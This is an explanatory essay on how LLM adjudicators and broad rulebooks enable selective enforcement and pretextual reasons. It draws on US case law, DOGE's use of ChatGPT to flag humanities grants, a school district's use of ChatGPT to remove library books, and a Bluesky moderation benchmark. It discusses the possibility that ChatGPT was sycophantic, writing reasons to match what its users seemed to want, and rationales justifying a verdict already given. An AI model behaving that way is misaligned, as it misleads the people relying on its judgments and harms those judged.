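# LLM judges, broad rulebooks and the risk of selective enforcement

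## How a long rulebook lets an enforcer choose whom to punish

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to reply to text with text. Organisations now use LLMs to judge conduct. Someone gives the model a policy and a case, such as a social media post, an employee's messages or a research grant, and asks whether the case breaks the policy. A model in this role is an LLM adjudicator.

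LLM judges are appealing because they read quickly, cost little and produce fluent explanations of their answers. But if the policy they apply is long or vague enough to catch almost anyone, whoever runs the model can pick a target first and get a plausible written reason afterwards. Lawyers have worried about human officials doing the same thing since the nineteenth century, and much of what they worked out also applies to LLM judges.

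### Inputs, outputs and three different faults

An LLM adjudicator receives a policy, a case and a question, and returns a verdict, usually with a written rationale. People control every input, and often the same people control all of them. Managers or legislators write the policy. Somebody assembles the case by choosing the employee, five messages out of five thousand, and how much of the surrounding conversation to include. Somebody also words the question, and wording it as "Which rules has this person broken?" rather than "Does this message break rule 14?" presupposes a breach. The operator also picks the model, how many times to run it and which answer to keep, and the person being judged normally controls none of this.

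Three things can go wrong, and people often run them together.

Random inconsistency means that the same case gets different verdicts for no good reason. Researchers measure it with the flip rate, the share of cases whose verdict changes when something irrelevant changes. A flip caused by the position or sequence of material in the prompt is an order effect, and one caused by the wording of the same facts, question or options is a framing effect. Researchers usually measure agreement between two judges with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. Two judges who each flag 10% of posts at random will still agree on 82% of them, mostly because both say "no breach". Kappa divides the agreement above that chance level by the maximum possible agreement above it, so 82% agreement scores 0, 91% scores 0.5 and 100% scores 1.

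Selective enforcement means applying a rule to some violators but not to comparable ones. Detecting it requires comparators, meaning people or items alike in the relevant respects. It also helps to know the base rate of violation, which is the share of ordinary people or items that the same adjudicator would find in breach.

A pretext is a stated reason that is not the real reason for a decision, though the violation it cites may be genuine. *Al Capone's Revenge* (Richman and Stuntz, 2005), an essay on pretextual prosecution, is named after the gangster whom the US government pursued for his other crimes and convicted of tax evasion. Selective justification produces pretexts because the enforcer chooses the target or the outcome first and then finds a rule that supports it. An LLM adjudicator's rationale is faithful if it names the factors that produced the model's verdict, but even a faithful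 rationale can serve as the organisation's pretext if the real decision was the choice of whose file to submit.

Consistent judgments therefore don't show that enforcement is fair. Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees, and 870 of them have broken its conduct policy in some small way. A manager who wants to get rid of five critics submits only their files to an adjudicator that never errs. If the critics behave like everyone else, it will find breaches in four or five of the files, and every finding will be correct. An auditor who reruns those files will see a flip rate of zero and a kappa of 1. The enforcement is still unfair, because nobody checked the other 995 files, about 865 of which also contain breaches.

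Inconsistency makes it easier for a manager to choose whom to punish, though. If a model finds a breach in a borderline file one time in ten, a manager who runs it ten times and keeps the harshest answer will get a breach about 65% of the time.

### Breadth by number and breadth by vagueness

A rulebook can put most people in violation in two ways. It can contain a great many clear rules, as traffic codes do. It's clear what a broken tail light is, but there are so many requirements that hardly anyone meets them all on every trip. Or it can contain a few rules worded so broadly that they can be applied to most people.

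In Reason's *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, the Boston defence lawyer Harvey Silverglate focuses on laws whose wording can be stretched. He starts with a 1922 Soviet law against "hooliganism", which the secret police could interpret as they liked, and then turns to American statutes. In 2004 prosecutors indicted Steven Kurtz, an art professor, for mail fraud after a bioterrorism investigation had found nothing. Kurtz used harmless bacteria in his work. He had ordered them through a colleague at another university, and the order form did not say that they were for him.

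Another of Silverglate's examples shows how the two kinds of breadth can compound each other. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids access to a computer "without authorization". In 2008 prosecutors in Los Angeles won a conviction on the theory that breaking a website's terms of service counts as such access, but the judge threw it out. If the theory had stood, that one vague phrase could have made it a federal crime to break any clause of any site's terms.

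Someone accused of breaking a precise rule can contest the facts, but when the rule is vague, the dispute is over what it means, and the adjudicator decides that. American courts can also strike down a criminal law for vagueness, as Silverglate notes, but they have no similar doctrine for a code that is merely too long.

### The chance of at least one breach

The effect of number is easy to calculate. Suppose a rulebook has N rules and a person breaks any given rule with probability p. The chance of keeping that rule is 1 − p. If breaches are independent, so that breaking one rule gives no hint about whether the person breaks another, the chance of keeping all N rules is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. Everyone else has broken something:

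chance of at least one breach = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each of 200 rules is broken independently by 1% of people, about 13% of people break none of them (0.99^200 ≈ 0.134). The other 87% break at least one, which gives the figure of 870 employees.

| Number of rules | Each broken by 1% of people | Each broken by 0.1% of people |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 50 | 39% | 5% |
| 200 | 87% | 18% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% |

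N counts the occasions for a breach, which can exceed the number of rules, so ten rules applied to twenty posts also make 200. A short policy can therefore have the same effect as a long one if the enforcer can look back through many posts.

The weak assumption behind the 87% figure is that breaches are independent. Real breaches cluster, because careless people break many rules and because rules overlap. At the extreme, if the same 1% of people break all 200 rules, only that 1% are ever in breach. Milder clustering also lowers the figure a good deal. Suppose a fifth of the staff commit all the breaches, and each of them has a 5% chance of breaking any given rule. Each rule still has a 1% breach rate overall, but only 20% of people break at least one. If instead the 200 rules fall into twenty bundles of ten, and anyone who breaks one rule in a bundle breaks the other nine, the share is 18%.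 The average is two breaches per person in all of these cases, but clustering concentrates them among fewer people. The 87% is therefore an illustration, and an organisation that wants to know its own base rate of violation has to measure it by running the adjudicator on a random sample of ordinary files.

The same calculation applies to false findings. Suppose an LLM adjudicator wrongly finds a breach in 1% of the checks it makes on innocent conduct. If it runs 200 such checks on a person who has broken no rules, the chance of at least one finding is again about 87%. Most innocent people checked this way would be accused of something, with a rationale attached to each accusation. False findings also cluster, which again lowers the figure, since a sarcastic message wrongly found to breach one rule about abusive speech will probably be found to breach similar rules. But an enforcer who only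 wants an excuse needs just one finding, and has no reason to check whether it is sound.

### The same argument about prosecutors

American criminal lawyers studied this problem first. Stuntz (2001), in *The Pathological Politics of Criminal Law*, argued that definitions of crimes do far less than people suppose to determine who goes to prison. They mainly empower prosecutors, whom he called the system's "real lawmakers", so someone who reads a criminal code to learn what conduct leads to prison will be badly misled. Huigens (2002), in *What Is and Is Not Pathological in Criminal Law*, thought Stuntz had misdiagnosed the trend, though he did not defend it. He argued that it was either not pathological or pathological for a reason Stuntz had ignored.

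Prosecutors seem to have known that broad laws let them choose whom to charge. *Ham Sandwich Nation* (Reynolds, 2013) retells Tim Wu's account of a game played in the federal prosecutors' office in Manhattan. Someone would name a famous person, such as Mother Teresa or John Lennon, and the junior prosecutors had to find a plausible crime to charge them with. The answers were usually drawn from the many broad, obscure offences in the federal code rather than crimes like murder or robbery. The game was an exercise in selective justification, and it required legal training.

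It is less certain how much ordinary conduct such codes catch. Silverglate's book is titled *Three Felonies a Day*, and in his Reason article he writes that the average working adult commits "several arguable federal felonies a day". That claim depends heavily on the word "arguable". The economist David Henderson, who admired the book, reported at Econlib in 2019 that he had looked at every page and found no support for the number in the title. He guessed that the true number was nearer three a month. Nobody appears to have measured it. The difference matters less to the argument about selection than it seems to, because a prosecutor needs only one breach, and three a month would still give the average person dozens a year.

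Non-enforcement is also ordinary, which complicates any complaint about it. Murray (2025), in *Prosecutorial Reform and the Myth of Individualized Enforcement*, cites a 1930 survey in which at least 90% of the district attorneys admitted that prosecutors in their jurisdictions commonly chose whether to enforce particular laws. They never enforced many laws at all. Murray writes that for much of the twentieth century the dominant picture of the prosecutor was of an almost mechanical enforcer of every statute, but that picture was an illusion. He also finds, however, that prosecutors ignore many laws in predictable patterns. Officials who enforce a law against nobody are not enforcing it selectively, but a problem arises when they revive it for one person.

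### When a court will look behind a valid charge

The classic case of unequal enforcement is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Yick Wo v. Hopkins*, from 1886. San Francisco had made it a crime to run a laundry in a wooden building without the consent of the board of supervisors. About 310 of the city's roughly 320 laundries were wooden, so nearly all of them needed the board's consent. Yick Wo had run his laundry in the same building for 22 years, and both the fire wardens and the health officer had approved it. The board refused him and 200 other Chinese applicants, but granted all but one of the applications from people who were not Chinese. Police arrested more than 150 Chinese launderers, while eighty-odd launderers who were not Chinese kept working in wooden buildings.

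The Court ruled for Yick Wo even though he had broken the ordinance. It held that a law violates the Constitution if officials administer it with unjust discrimination by race between people in similar circumstances. The evidence was unusually good because it concerned a single rule, included a complete count of the trade, and showed a nearly perfect split by race.

The U.S. Supreme Court was much less receptive to an argument about pretext in *Michael Whren v. United States* (1996). Plainclothes vice officers in Washington grew suspicious of two young Black men in a truck that had waited more than 20 seconds at a stop sign. When the truck turned without signalling and sped off, the officers stopped it and saw what appeared to be crack cocaine. The defendants conceded the traffic violation but argued that traffic rules are so many and so minute that an officer can find almost any driver in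 breach. They said the test should therefore be whether a reasonable officer would have made the stop for the reason given. They could also point to a local police regulation that barred plainclothes officers from making routine traffic stops.

The Court rejected all of these arguments. It held that when officers have probable cause to believe a driver has broken the law, their motives are irrelevant to the ordinary Fourth Amendment analysis of searches and seizures. Complaints about racially selective enforcement belong under the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The justices answered the argument about the code's length by saying they knew of no principle for deciding when a code becomes "so expansive and so commonly violated" that breaking it no longer justifies enforcement. That is a fair point, and the formula above doesn't provide such a principle either, because its curve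 rises smoothly from 10% to 99% with no obvious place to draw a line.

That leaves equal protection, but *United States v. Armstrong*, also from 1996, made such claims hard to bring. A defendant must show both a discriminatory effect and a discriminatory purpose. According to Stojanovic's (1997) summary of the ruling in *Constitutional Law*, a defendant must produce evidence tending to show that the government treated similarly situated people differently before obtaining the government's records. But the government usually holds the evidence about the people it let go. Courts also read "similarly situated" narrowly, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia has observed. Under *United States v. Nathan Wilson*, committing the same crime in the same place is not enough to make two people similarly situated.

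The barrier is high, but some defendants overcome it. Kseniia Petrova, a Russian researcher at Harvard Medical School, failed to declare preserved frog embryos at Boston's airport in February 2025. Customs officers cancelled her visa, and she challenged her detention in court. Prosecutors charged her with smuggling only in May, two days before a hearing in that challenge. In *United States of America v. Kseniia Petrova* (2026), a magistrate judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts assumed that the alleged facts amounted to smuggling but still ordered the government to hand over records. The judge relied on the timing of the charge, signs that the investigation had come from national headquarters, and a former customs lawyer who had seen no such prosecution in 35 years. *The Justice Department's Abandoned Frog Embryo Smuggling Case* (Schumer, 2026) reports that prosecutors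 cited "resource costs" when they dropped the case on November 3, 2026, after a further ruling for Petrova. Their motive for charging her therefore remains unproved. Bloomberg Law's *Selective Prosecution Claim in Chicago ICE Protest Case Set Back* (2026) reports that another judge curtailed a similar request from four protesters after prosecutors asserted that no relevant communications with the White House existed.

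These constitutional limits bind governments. A private platform or employer answers to other law, such as the tests for pretext in employment cases.

### Cheap searching, cheap reasons

Until recently, finding a rule violation to justify punishing a chosen person took a lot of work. Suppose an employee has left 50,000 messages on a firm's servers. At a minute each, reading them takes one person about five months, and the reader has to know the rulebook well enough to spot a breach. A firm might do that for a serious enemy, but not for everyone who annoyed a manager. An LLM can search the same archive with the whole policy in its prompt, for little money and without a lawyer.

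Writing the reasons for a punishment also used to take effort. A person had to draft them, perhaps sign them, and might balk if they were weak. A model will write a competent paragraph for each alleged breach, and a new set if the first does not persuade. This matters more when the rules are vague and someone has to argue that the conduct falls within the words. An enforcer with a long list of precise rules gains most from being able to search quickly for one that fits.

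Kolt (2026) argues in *Superintelligence and Law* that enforcement has always been partial because people and their organisations can detect and process only so much. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, could lift that limit. Part of Kolt's concern is that the companies that build the agents could direct them to enforce only the laws that suit their business, and that authoritarian governments could use them against dissent.

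### Enforcing every rule against everyone

Making checks easier could also make enforcement less selective. If officials choose whom to check because they cannot check everyone, a tool that can check everyone removes that excuse, and perhaps the opportunity to choose. A speed camera, for example, measures every passing car, whoever is driving. Kolt acknowledges in a footnote that AI might produce more consistent law and so strengthen the rule of law. *Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* discusses searches, such as DNA matching, that start from the details of a crime and can keep information from the police until there is a very high probability that they have the right person. The prosecutors' game in Manhattan started from a name instead. For LLM adjudicators, the equivalent of a filtered search would be to run every file, or a random sample, with the names hidden.

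This argument is probably right about selectivity alone. The objections are mostly about the other effects of full enforcement. *Filtered Dragnets* warns that detecting crime too well would aggravate existing problems in American criminal law, which forbids too many barely harmful acts and punishes too harshly. Kolt adds that "perfect enforcement" could crush civil disobedience and punish people who challenge a law before a court has heard them. In *AI Microdirectives Could Soon Be Used for Law Enforcement*, Penney and Schneier (2023) fear that constant machine-made legal instructions would frighten people out of speaking and acting freely, and that the accused could not contest the machine's findings. They cite the breathalyser as a precedent, since courts have found serious flaws in the devices and their software, yet defendants still struggle to get access to the source code.

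A firm that checked all 1,000 employees against its 200 rules would also face a practical problem, because it would have about 870 people to discipline and could not dismiss them all. It would do better to shorten the rulebook, or to act only on the few breaches that do real harm and say so in advance. If it kept all 870 findings on file and acted on a handful, it would still be choosing whom to punish, only after the check rather than before it, and the manager with five critics would already have a record of their breaches.

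## ChatGPT and the cancelled humanities grants, 2025–2026

In early April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, to scholars, museums, universities and other organisations. The grants came from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds work in history, literature, philosophy and similar fields. Two officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a body that President Trump set up in January 2025 to cut spending, chose which grants to cancel. NEH's own staff had cleared most of the projects. For most of those cleared projects, the officials recorded a sentence written by ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, as the reason for cancelling.

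Three scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and seven grant recipients sued. Their case, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, brought out spreadsheets, emails and sworn testimony about the cancellations. The American Council of Learned Societies' *Plaintiffs’ Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026) gives the plaintiffs' version, listing facts they thought nobody could seriously contest. In May 2026, Judge Colleen McMahon accepted most of that version and held the cancellations unlawful in her *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*.

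### From staff ratings to termination letters

On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, Trump ordered agencies to end grants for "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) as far as the law allowed. DEI is a loose name for efforts to include groups that institutions have shut out and to treat them fairly. A second order that day targeted "gender ideology". NEH staff then reviewed every award since President Biden took office in January 2021. They rated each one high, medium or low for how far it promoted DEI or "gender ideology", or "N/A" if they saw no risk that it did. According to the American Council of Learned Societies, they rated a book about Black and Indigenous farmers in the Midwest "high". McMahon found that these ratings ended no grants by themselves but gave DOGE an inventory to work from.

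Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of DOGE first met NEH's leaders on March 12. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or judged humanities projects before. Fox had already searched grant descriptions for words he called "Detection Codes", including "tribal", "gay", "equality" and "melting pot", and had sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". The American Council of Learned Societies points out that he had not searched for "white" or "heterosexual". On the day of the meeting, Cavanaugh sent NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, a spreadsheet called "Biden Grants" and suggested that the government could presumably claw back the roughly $322 million still unspent.

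NEH handed over its ratings the next day. By the plaintiffs' account, Fox marked every grant that staff had rated as DEI, including those rated "low". That left 1,162 grants with an "N/A". Fox gave ChatGPT the short description of each with a standard question, and copied the answers word for word into a spreadsheet column headed "DEI Rationale". For the grants that staff had flagged, the column held only a note that NEH had identified DEI involvement. The merged list had 1,057 grants marked "Yes".

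When McDonald received the list, he did not know that a chatbot had written the reasons, but he could see that some of them were bad. On April 1 he emailed Fox to ask that DOGE spare any project whose stated rationale showed no DEI component, and added that the decision was DOGE's. Fox and Cavanaugh refused. Fox then sent the termination letters from an email account outside NEH's system, with a signature that DOGE staff had typed for McDonald. McMahon concluded that DOGE had made the decisions and that NEH's chairman, the only person involved who had legal power over the grants, had let DOGE use his name.

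### What the question let in

Fox asked ChatGPT, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to respond factually in under 120 characters, beginning with "Yes." or "No." and adding a brief explanation. The American Council of Learned Societies also quotes an instruction, which McMahon leaves out, not to use the phrases "this initiative" or "this description". That would make sense if Fox meant to paste the answers into a column. But two of the answers in the ruling contain those phrases, and one of them runs to nearly 180 characters. Either Fox used more than one version of the prompt or ChatGPT did not follow it closely.

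A project can "relate at all" to DEI without promoting it, so Fox's question set a very low threshold for flagging a grant. NEH staff had used a higher one, rating how far each project promoted DEI, and the president's order asked agencies to identify grantees who had received money to "provide or advance" it. One of the 1,162 grants paid for a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black people during Reconstruction, the period after the American Civil War. ChatGPT answered "Yes" because the massacre had significantly affected Black civil rights. That is true, so "Yes" was a defensible answer to Fox's question. The staff's "N/A" was a defensible answer to theirs, since a film can be about a massacre without promoting a diversity policy. Not every "Yes" was therefore an error by the model. Much of the damage came from applying the lower threshold to grants that staff had already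 cleared under the higher one.

Fox did not define DEI for ChatGPT and admitted that he was unsure how it understood the term. According to the American Council of Learned Societies, he himself counted any grant about a particular ethnicity, culture, race, gender or religion. ChatGPT sometimes applied the term even more broadly. It flagged a whaling museum's new pavilion because the museum wanted the experience to be "inclusive", and the restoration of the oldest surviving Dutch colonial building in Albany, New York, because the work would celebrate the culture of the Dutch colonial period. McMahon comments that the Dutch settlers were not a marginalised group, and the Albany answer seems to conflict with the plaintiffs' claim that ChatGPT never classified a grant as DEI for involving a white or other majority group.

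Words like "inclusive" were likely to appear in these descriptions because Congress told NEH to support work that reflects the "diversity and richness" of American culture, and to give particular regard to underrepresented scholars and institutions. Applicants therefore had a reason to use that vocabulary whatever their project was about. The full applications might have corrected the impression it gave, but ChatGPT received only the short descriptions in the spreadsheet, and Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox had not looked at the applications either.

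Fox also required ChatGPT to give a reason after every verdict. An LLM writes its reply a piece at a time, so unless it works through the case first, an opening "Yes" commits it to explaining why the answer is yes. A project called "How the City Became Plastic" was about the companies that pushed American cities to rewrite their building codes and waste programmes in favour of plastics. ChatGPT wrote that the description "highlights how the plastics industry influenced municipal government officials", and ended with the tag "#DEI". That is a fair summary of the project, but it gives no reason for the label. Someone scrolling through a thousand rows might not notice, because the cell in the "DEI Rationale" column looks as full as all the others.

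Perhaps Fox's most important choice was to use ChatGPT only on grants that staff had cleared. He did not ask it whether the grants that staff had flagged, some of them as "low", had much to do with DEI. ChatGPT could therefore add grants to the list but could not remove any that staff had misjudged. A wrong "Yes" caused someone to lose a grant, or at least supplied the stated reason for cancelling it.

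### How little a "No" was worth

The 1,057 grants on the list include those that staff had flagged earlier, so the number that ChatGPT flagged has to be worked out. The American Council of Learned Societies counts about 400 Biden-era grants that neither staff nor ChatGPT had marked as DEI. If those are the grants for which ChatGPT answered "No", it answered "Yes" for about 760 of the 1,162, or roughly two thirds, and the other 295 or so on the list came from the staff.

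| Group of grants | Approximate number | Reason DOGE recorded | Spared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff rated high, medium or low | 295 | NEH had identified DEI involvement | None |
| Staff rated "N/A", ChatGPT answered "Yes" | 760 | ChatGPT's sentence | None |
| Staff rated "N/A", ChatGPT answered "No" | 400 | Presumed wasteful | About 40 |

The zeros are based on Cavanaugh's testimony that a grant related to DEI could not go on the list of grants to keep. The plaintiffs say DOGE treated the last group of grants as wasteful unless they fitted the new administration's priorities. McDonald and a colleague could propose exceptions, but only for projects about the American Revolution or ones whose loss would look bad for the administration. About 40 grants survived, including those for the papers of George Washington, Thomas Jefferson and Albert Einstein.

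Every project that ChatGPT flagged lost its grant, and so did about nine in ten of those it cleared. ChatGPT's answer mostly changed the reason that DOGE recorded, which comes close to selective justification. McMahon states that DOGE ended the 1,057 listed grants solely because of DEI. That is hard to be sure of, given what happened to the other 400. DOGE would probably have cancelled most of the 1,057 anyway because they were Biden-era grants, and McMahon finds elsewhere in the ruling that DOGE targeted them for that as well.

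Fox seems to have sincerely believed that the grants were related to DEI, rather than using it as a pretext, even if that belief decided few individual cases. He testified that he agreed with ChatGPT about the Colfax documentary because the film focused on "a singular race". He said much the same about a film on Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust. The government also conceded that it had ended grants because of their perceived relation to DEI.

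The termination letters fit the definition of a pretext better than anything ChatGPT wrote. Fox had drafted them with a DOGE lawyer, and they do not mention DEI. The version that McMahon reproduces told recipients that their grant no longer served the agency's needs and priorities, that it "materially fails to comply" with its terms, and that an executive order of February 19 obliged NEH to drop everything the law did not require it to do. Non-compliance is the traditional ground for ending an NEH grant. Adam Wolfson, who had worked there for about twenty years, could remember only a couple of terminations, all for breaking the terms. But DOGE had not found that any particular recipient had broken any. The February order does not mention NEH, as the American Council of Learned Societies notes from McDonald's testimony.

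The "DEI Rationale" column almost went undisclosed. The government first gave the court 27 documents as the complete record of the decision, none of which mentioned keyword searches or ChatGPT. It produced about 3,700 more only after McMahon ordered it to in December 2025, and then tried to withhold 96 of those as privileged, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. McMahon ordered it to produce those too. A recipient who had only the letter could have disputed the February order or argued that she had kept to the terms of her grant, but she would not have known that the recorded case against her project was one sentence from ChatGPT.

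### Who answers for the output

According to McMahon, the government argued that if anyone had classified grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. In the milder words she quotes from its brief, Fox used ChatGPT to bring out the context of a grant and to inform the rationale. She dismissed both versions. The argument reminded her of the comedian Flip Wilson, whose character Geraldine used to say that the devil had made her do it, and she added that lawyers who file briefs with invented citations could blame ChatGPT in the same way.

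The judge held that when officials act on such classifications, the classifications are "the Government's own for constitutional purposes". She reasoned that DOGE had picked ChatGPT, written the question, set the criterion (any relation to DEI) and adopted the answers. Fox called the answers an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government could name one grant that he had kept because he read ChatGPT's rationale and disagreed with it.

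It is difficult to see how the government could have won this point. The decision was Fox's whether he relied on ChatGPT's answers or used them only as background. The government's argument requires that nobody was responsible for the result, but Fox defended the individual classifications under oath.

On that basis, McMahon found that DOGE had violated the First Amendment by penalising grants for the viewpoint they seemed to express and for their association with the previous administration. She also found that DOGE had denied equal protection by sorting grants by race, religion, sex and similar traits. Finally, she held that DOGE had no statutory authority over NEH's grants, so the cancellations would have been unlawful whatever the reasons for them.

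Part of McMahon's equal protection analysis is a rough comparator test of two grants. One paid for discussions of Chinese American veterans' experiences, and ChatGPT answered "Yes" because the project aimed to "uplift and recognize" those veterans. The other brought veterans and other people in West Texas together to read war literature, and ChatGPT answered "No" because the project was about veterans. McMahon notes that DOGE marked the first project for termination but not the second, and concludes that only race separated them. The contrast is striking, but it comes from a single pair of grants, and their descriptions differ in wording and purpose as well as in whose service they concern.

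The case would be harder if an official asked a careful question, read the answers, and did not know that the model treats some groups differently. McMahon's language is broad enough to cover that official, because she faults Fox for doing nothing to ensure that ChatGPT's interpretation of DEI would not discriminate by race. But equal protection claims often depend on whether the official had a discriminatory purpose, as the claim in *Armstrong* did. McMahon did not have to decide how to treat an unwitting user, because Fox endorsed the racial reasons himself.

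McMahon also left open whether an agency may ask a chatbot an undefined, one-line question about a lawful criterion and act on the answers without reading them, which is the question that matters most for ordinary uses of LLM adjudicators. The plaintiffs had argued that the process was "arbitrary and capricious", the test that American courts apply to careless decisions by government agencies. She did not rule on that argument because recent Supreme Court orders have made it unclear which court can hear such claims about grants. Her ruling does forbid the government to use ChatGPT to search for disfavoured viewpoints.

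### Did ChatGPT give Fox the reasons he wanted?

McMahon goes beyond the documents when she writes that it would "hardly be surprising" if ChatGPT had inferred from DOGE's repeated requests that Fox and Cavanaugh wanted grounds for calling grants DEI, and had supplied them to satisfy that demand. AI researchers call this tendency sycophancy. Her evidence is that so many of the rationales contain no reasoning.

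The idea is plausible, because chatbots tend to go along with what their users seem to want, but the prompt gives it little support. Fox did not tell ChatGPT that he was looking for grants to cancel. He asked for a factual answer and allowed a "No". On the estimate above, he got a "No" about a third of the time, which is a high share if the model was only telling him what he seemed to want to hear. "Repeated requests" could have had an effect only if ChatGPT could see the earlier ones when it answered the later ones, for example if Fox kept them all in one conversation. Neither the ruling nor the plaintiffs' statement establishes how he submitted them. McMahon also mentions the tools' "hallucinatory propensities", meaning their tendency to state invented things as fact, which is a different fault. But ChatGPT correctly reported that the whaling museum wanted an inclusive experience, and then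 drew a silly conclusion from it.

The very low threshold ("relate at all") and the undefined term "DEI" probably explain most of the "Yes" answers, even if ChatGPT wasn't guessing what Fox wanted. They don't explain why it classed plastics regulation as DEI, or why it flagged an edition of ancient Roman laws on the ground that it would contribute to understanding Roman history and law. ChatGPT may have given such answers because it had to justify a "Yes" it had already given, because of sycophancy, or through plain error. The cause can't be determined from the rationales alone, since they would read much the same in each case.

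A rerun could narrow down what caused the verdicts. Researchers could give the model each of the 1,162 descriptions several times, always in a fresh conversation, to see how many verdicts flip by chance. They could then change one thing at a time. Replacing "relate at all to" with "promote" would measure the effect of the threshold, and adding a definition would measure the effect of leaving it out. To test McMahon's suggestion, they could compare the answer a description gets by itself with the answer it gets after a hundred earlier questions about DEI and, separately, when the user admits to wanting grounds for termination. Researchers have run similar controlled comparisons on other material, to test both the effect of question wording and whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones.

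The court record contains no such rerun, and the plaintiffs didn't need one. They won on what DOGE did with the answers, and McMahon held that it made no difference whether any particular label was correct. An outsider could still attempt a rerun. ACLS's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026) reports that spreadsheets with the staff ratings and with DOGE's own review are public. The main obstacle is that OpenAI changes ChatGPT often, and a different version might give different answers for reasons unrelated to Fox's prompt.

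### The library books in Mason City

Journalists did try to reproduce ChatGPT's answers in an earlier and much smaller case. In 2023 Iowa passed a law that required schools to remove library books containing descriptions or depictions of a sex act. The Mason City school district listed commonly challenged books, asked ChatGPT about each one using the law's terms, and removed 19 of them. Bridgette Exman, the assistant superintendent responsible, openly explained the method and said that reading every book was not feasible.

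Exman's question was better than Fox's because it used a fairly concrete term and asked whether a book contained something. The district also told the public what it had done. But ChatGPT arguably had worse evidence to work from. It had a description of each NEH grant, whereas Exman gave it only book titles, so it had to rely on whatever it had learned about the books in training.

*Popular Science* magazine then asked ChatGPT about the same 19 books. ChatGPT put only four of them in its category for explicit or sexual content, and described the rest as having mature themes with little or no explicit material. This discrepancy is a good reason to distrust the removals, but it doesn't measure how often ChatGPT gives inconsistent answers. The magazine asked about "explicit or sexual scenes", while the district had asked about a description or depiction of a sex act, and a book can contain a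 brief, inexplicit description of one. The magazine also submitted the titles together as a list, while the district had submitted them one at a time. Either difference could have changed the answers, and so could chance, because ChatGPT often words its reply differently when someone asks the same thing twice. Reading the book was the only firm way to check a verdict, and the district had ruled that out.

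### The appeal

McMahon ordered the government to rescind the termination letters and barred it from giving the money to anyone else on the basis of those letters. She did not order it to pay the grants. The government appealed on July 6, 2026 to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. In August McMahon set aside 2.5% of the grant money as it is paid out, in case the plaintiffs' lawyers later win fees from it (they had asked for 15%). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing late that month. The scholarly associations have a separate appeal, dating from August 2025, over the closing of NEH offices and programmes, according to the Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. That appeal does not concern ChatGPT.

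The government's best argument on appeal may be about jurisdiction, which also has nothing to do with ChatGPT. In two emergency orders in 2025, the Supreme Court indicated that disputes over cancelled federal grants often belong in the Court of Federal Claims, a specialised court that can award money but has no general power to issue orders like McMahon's. McMahon answered that these plaintiffs were enforcing the Constitution, not a contract. If the appeals judges disagree, they could throw out her ruling without deciding who is responsible for what ChatGPT wrote.

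## Two models applying Bluesky's moderation policy

Fox gave ChatGPT one undefined term to apply, but social media platforms have written policies that run to thousands of words, and researchers can test how models apply them. Bluesky is the easiest platform to study because it publishes the moderation labels it attaches to posts, which most platforms don't. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) collected 4,000 Bluesky posts, judged each by hand, and then had a range of AI models judge the same posts under Bluesky's policy. They call the collection ModerationBench.

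The researchers divided platform policies into three parts. Labels are short definitions of what the platform acts on, such as "rude" or "threat". Principles, which the researchers call the policy's rationale, explain what the platform wants to protect. Details set out what falls under each label and what is exempt. The length of each part varies greatly between platforms.

| Words in each part | Bluesky | X | TikTok | Meta |
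|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 242 | 423 | 2,810 | 1,854 |
| Principles | 1,574 | 2,668 | 1,993 | 3,156 |
| Details | 1,198 | 6,321 | 5,840 | 21,288 |
| Total | 3,014 | 9,412 | 10,643 | 26,298 |

The researchers counted 177 rules in Bluesky's policy: 11 among the labels, 88 among the principles and 78 among the details. Some are permissions. Bluesky didn't write all of the rules. It keeps its human moderators' instructions private, so the researchers assembled the details from phrases in Bluesky's transparency report and from the documentation of Hive, a company whose image classifier Bluesky uses. They used Anthropic's model Claude to turn the Hive material into policy points. The models therefore applied a reasonable reconstruction of Bluesky's rules.

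The posts came in four groups of 1,000.

| Group | How the researchers chose the posts | Unsafe, by their own judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Random | From everything posted between March and December 2025 | 2.7% |
| Moderated | From posts Bluesky had labelled, balanced across nine labels | 83.7% |
| Near-moderated | The unlabelled posts most similar to the moderated ones | 34.6% |
| Safe | From verified organisations, such as news outlets and universities | 0% |

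Two of the researchers judged every post separately, and a third settled most of their disagreements. The first two agreed closely on whether a post was unsafe (a kappa of 0.81). But they were not professional moderators, and they saw each post without the conversation around it. The missing context matters most for insults. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), an overlapping team, upheld only 51% of Bluesky's "rude" labels in a companion audit, *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*. Nearly all of those posts were replies, so either Bluesky's moderators are often wrong about rudeness or the annotators couldn't see what had provoked it.

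The near-moderated posts are a rough comparison group. They resemble posts that Bluesky acted on, and about a third of them also broke the policy, but Bluesky didn't act on them. Someone at Bluesky who wanted to pick targets would therefore have many unpunished violations to choose from, though this doesn't show that anyone does so.

### More catches and more false findings

The researchers tested ten models that anyone can download and two, Gemini 3.5 and GPT-5.6, that run only on their makers' servers. For each post, a model had to choose either one label or no label. The table shows how the four leading models performed on random posts with the full policy in the prompt. Precision is the share of flagged posts that the annotators also judged unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe posts that the model flagged. F1 combines the two, and a perfect score is 1.

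| Moderator | Precision | Recall | F1 | Correct flags (approx.) | Wrong flags (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
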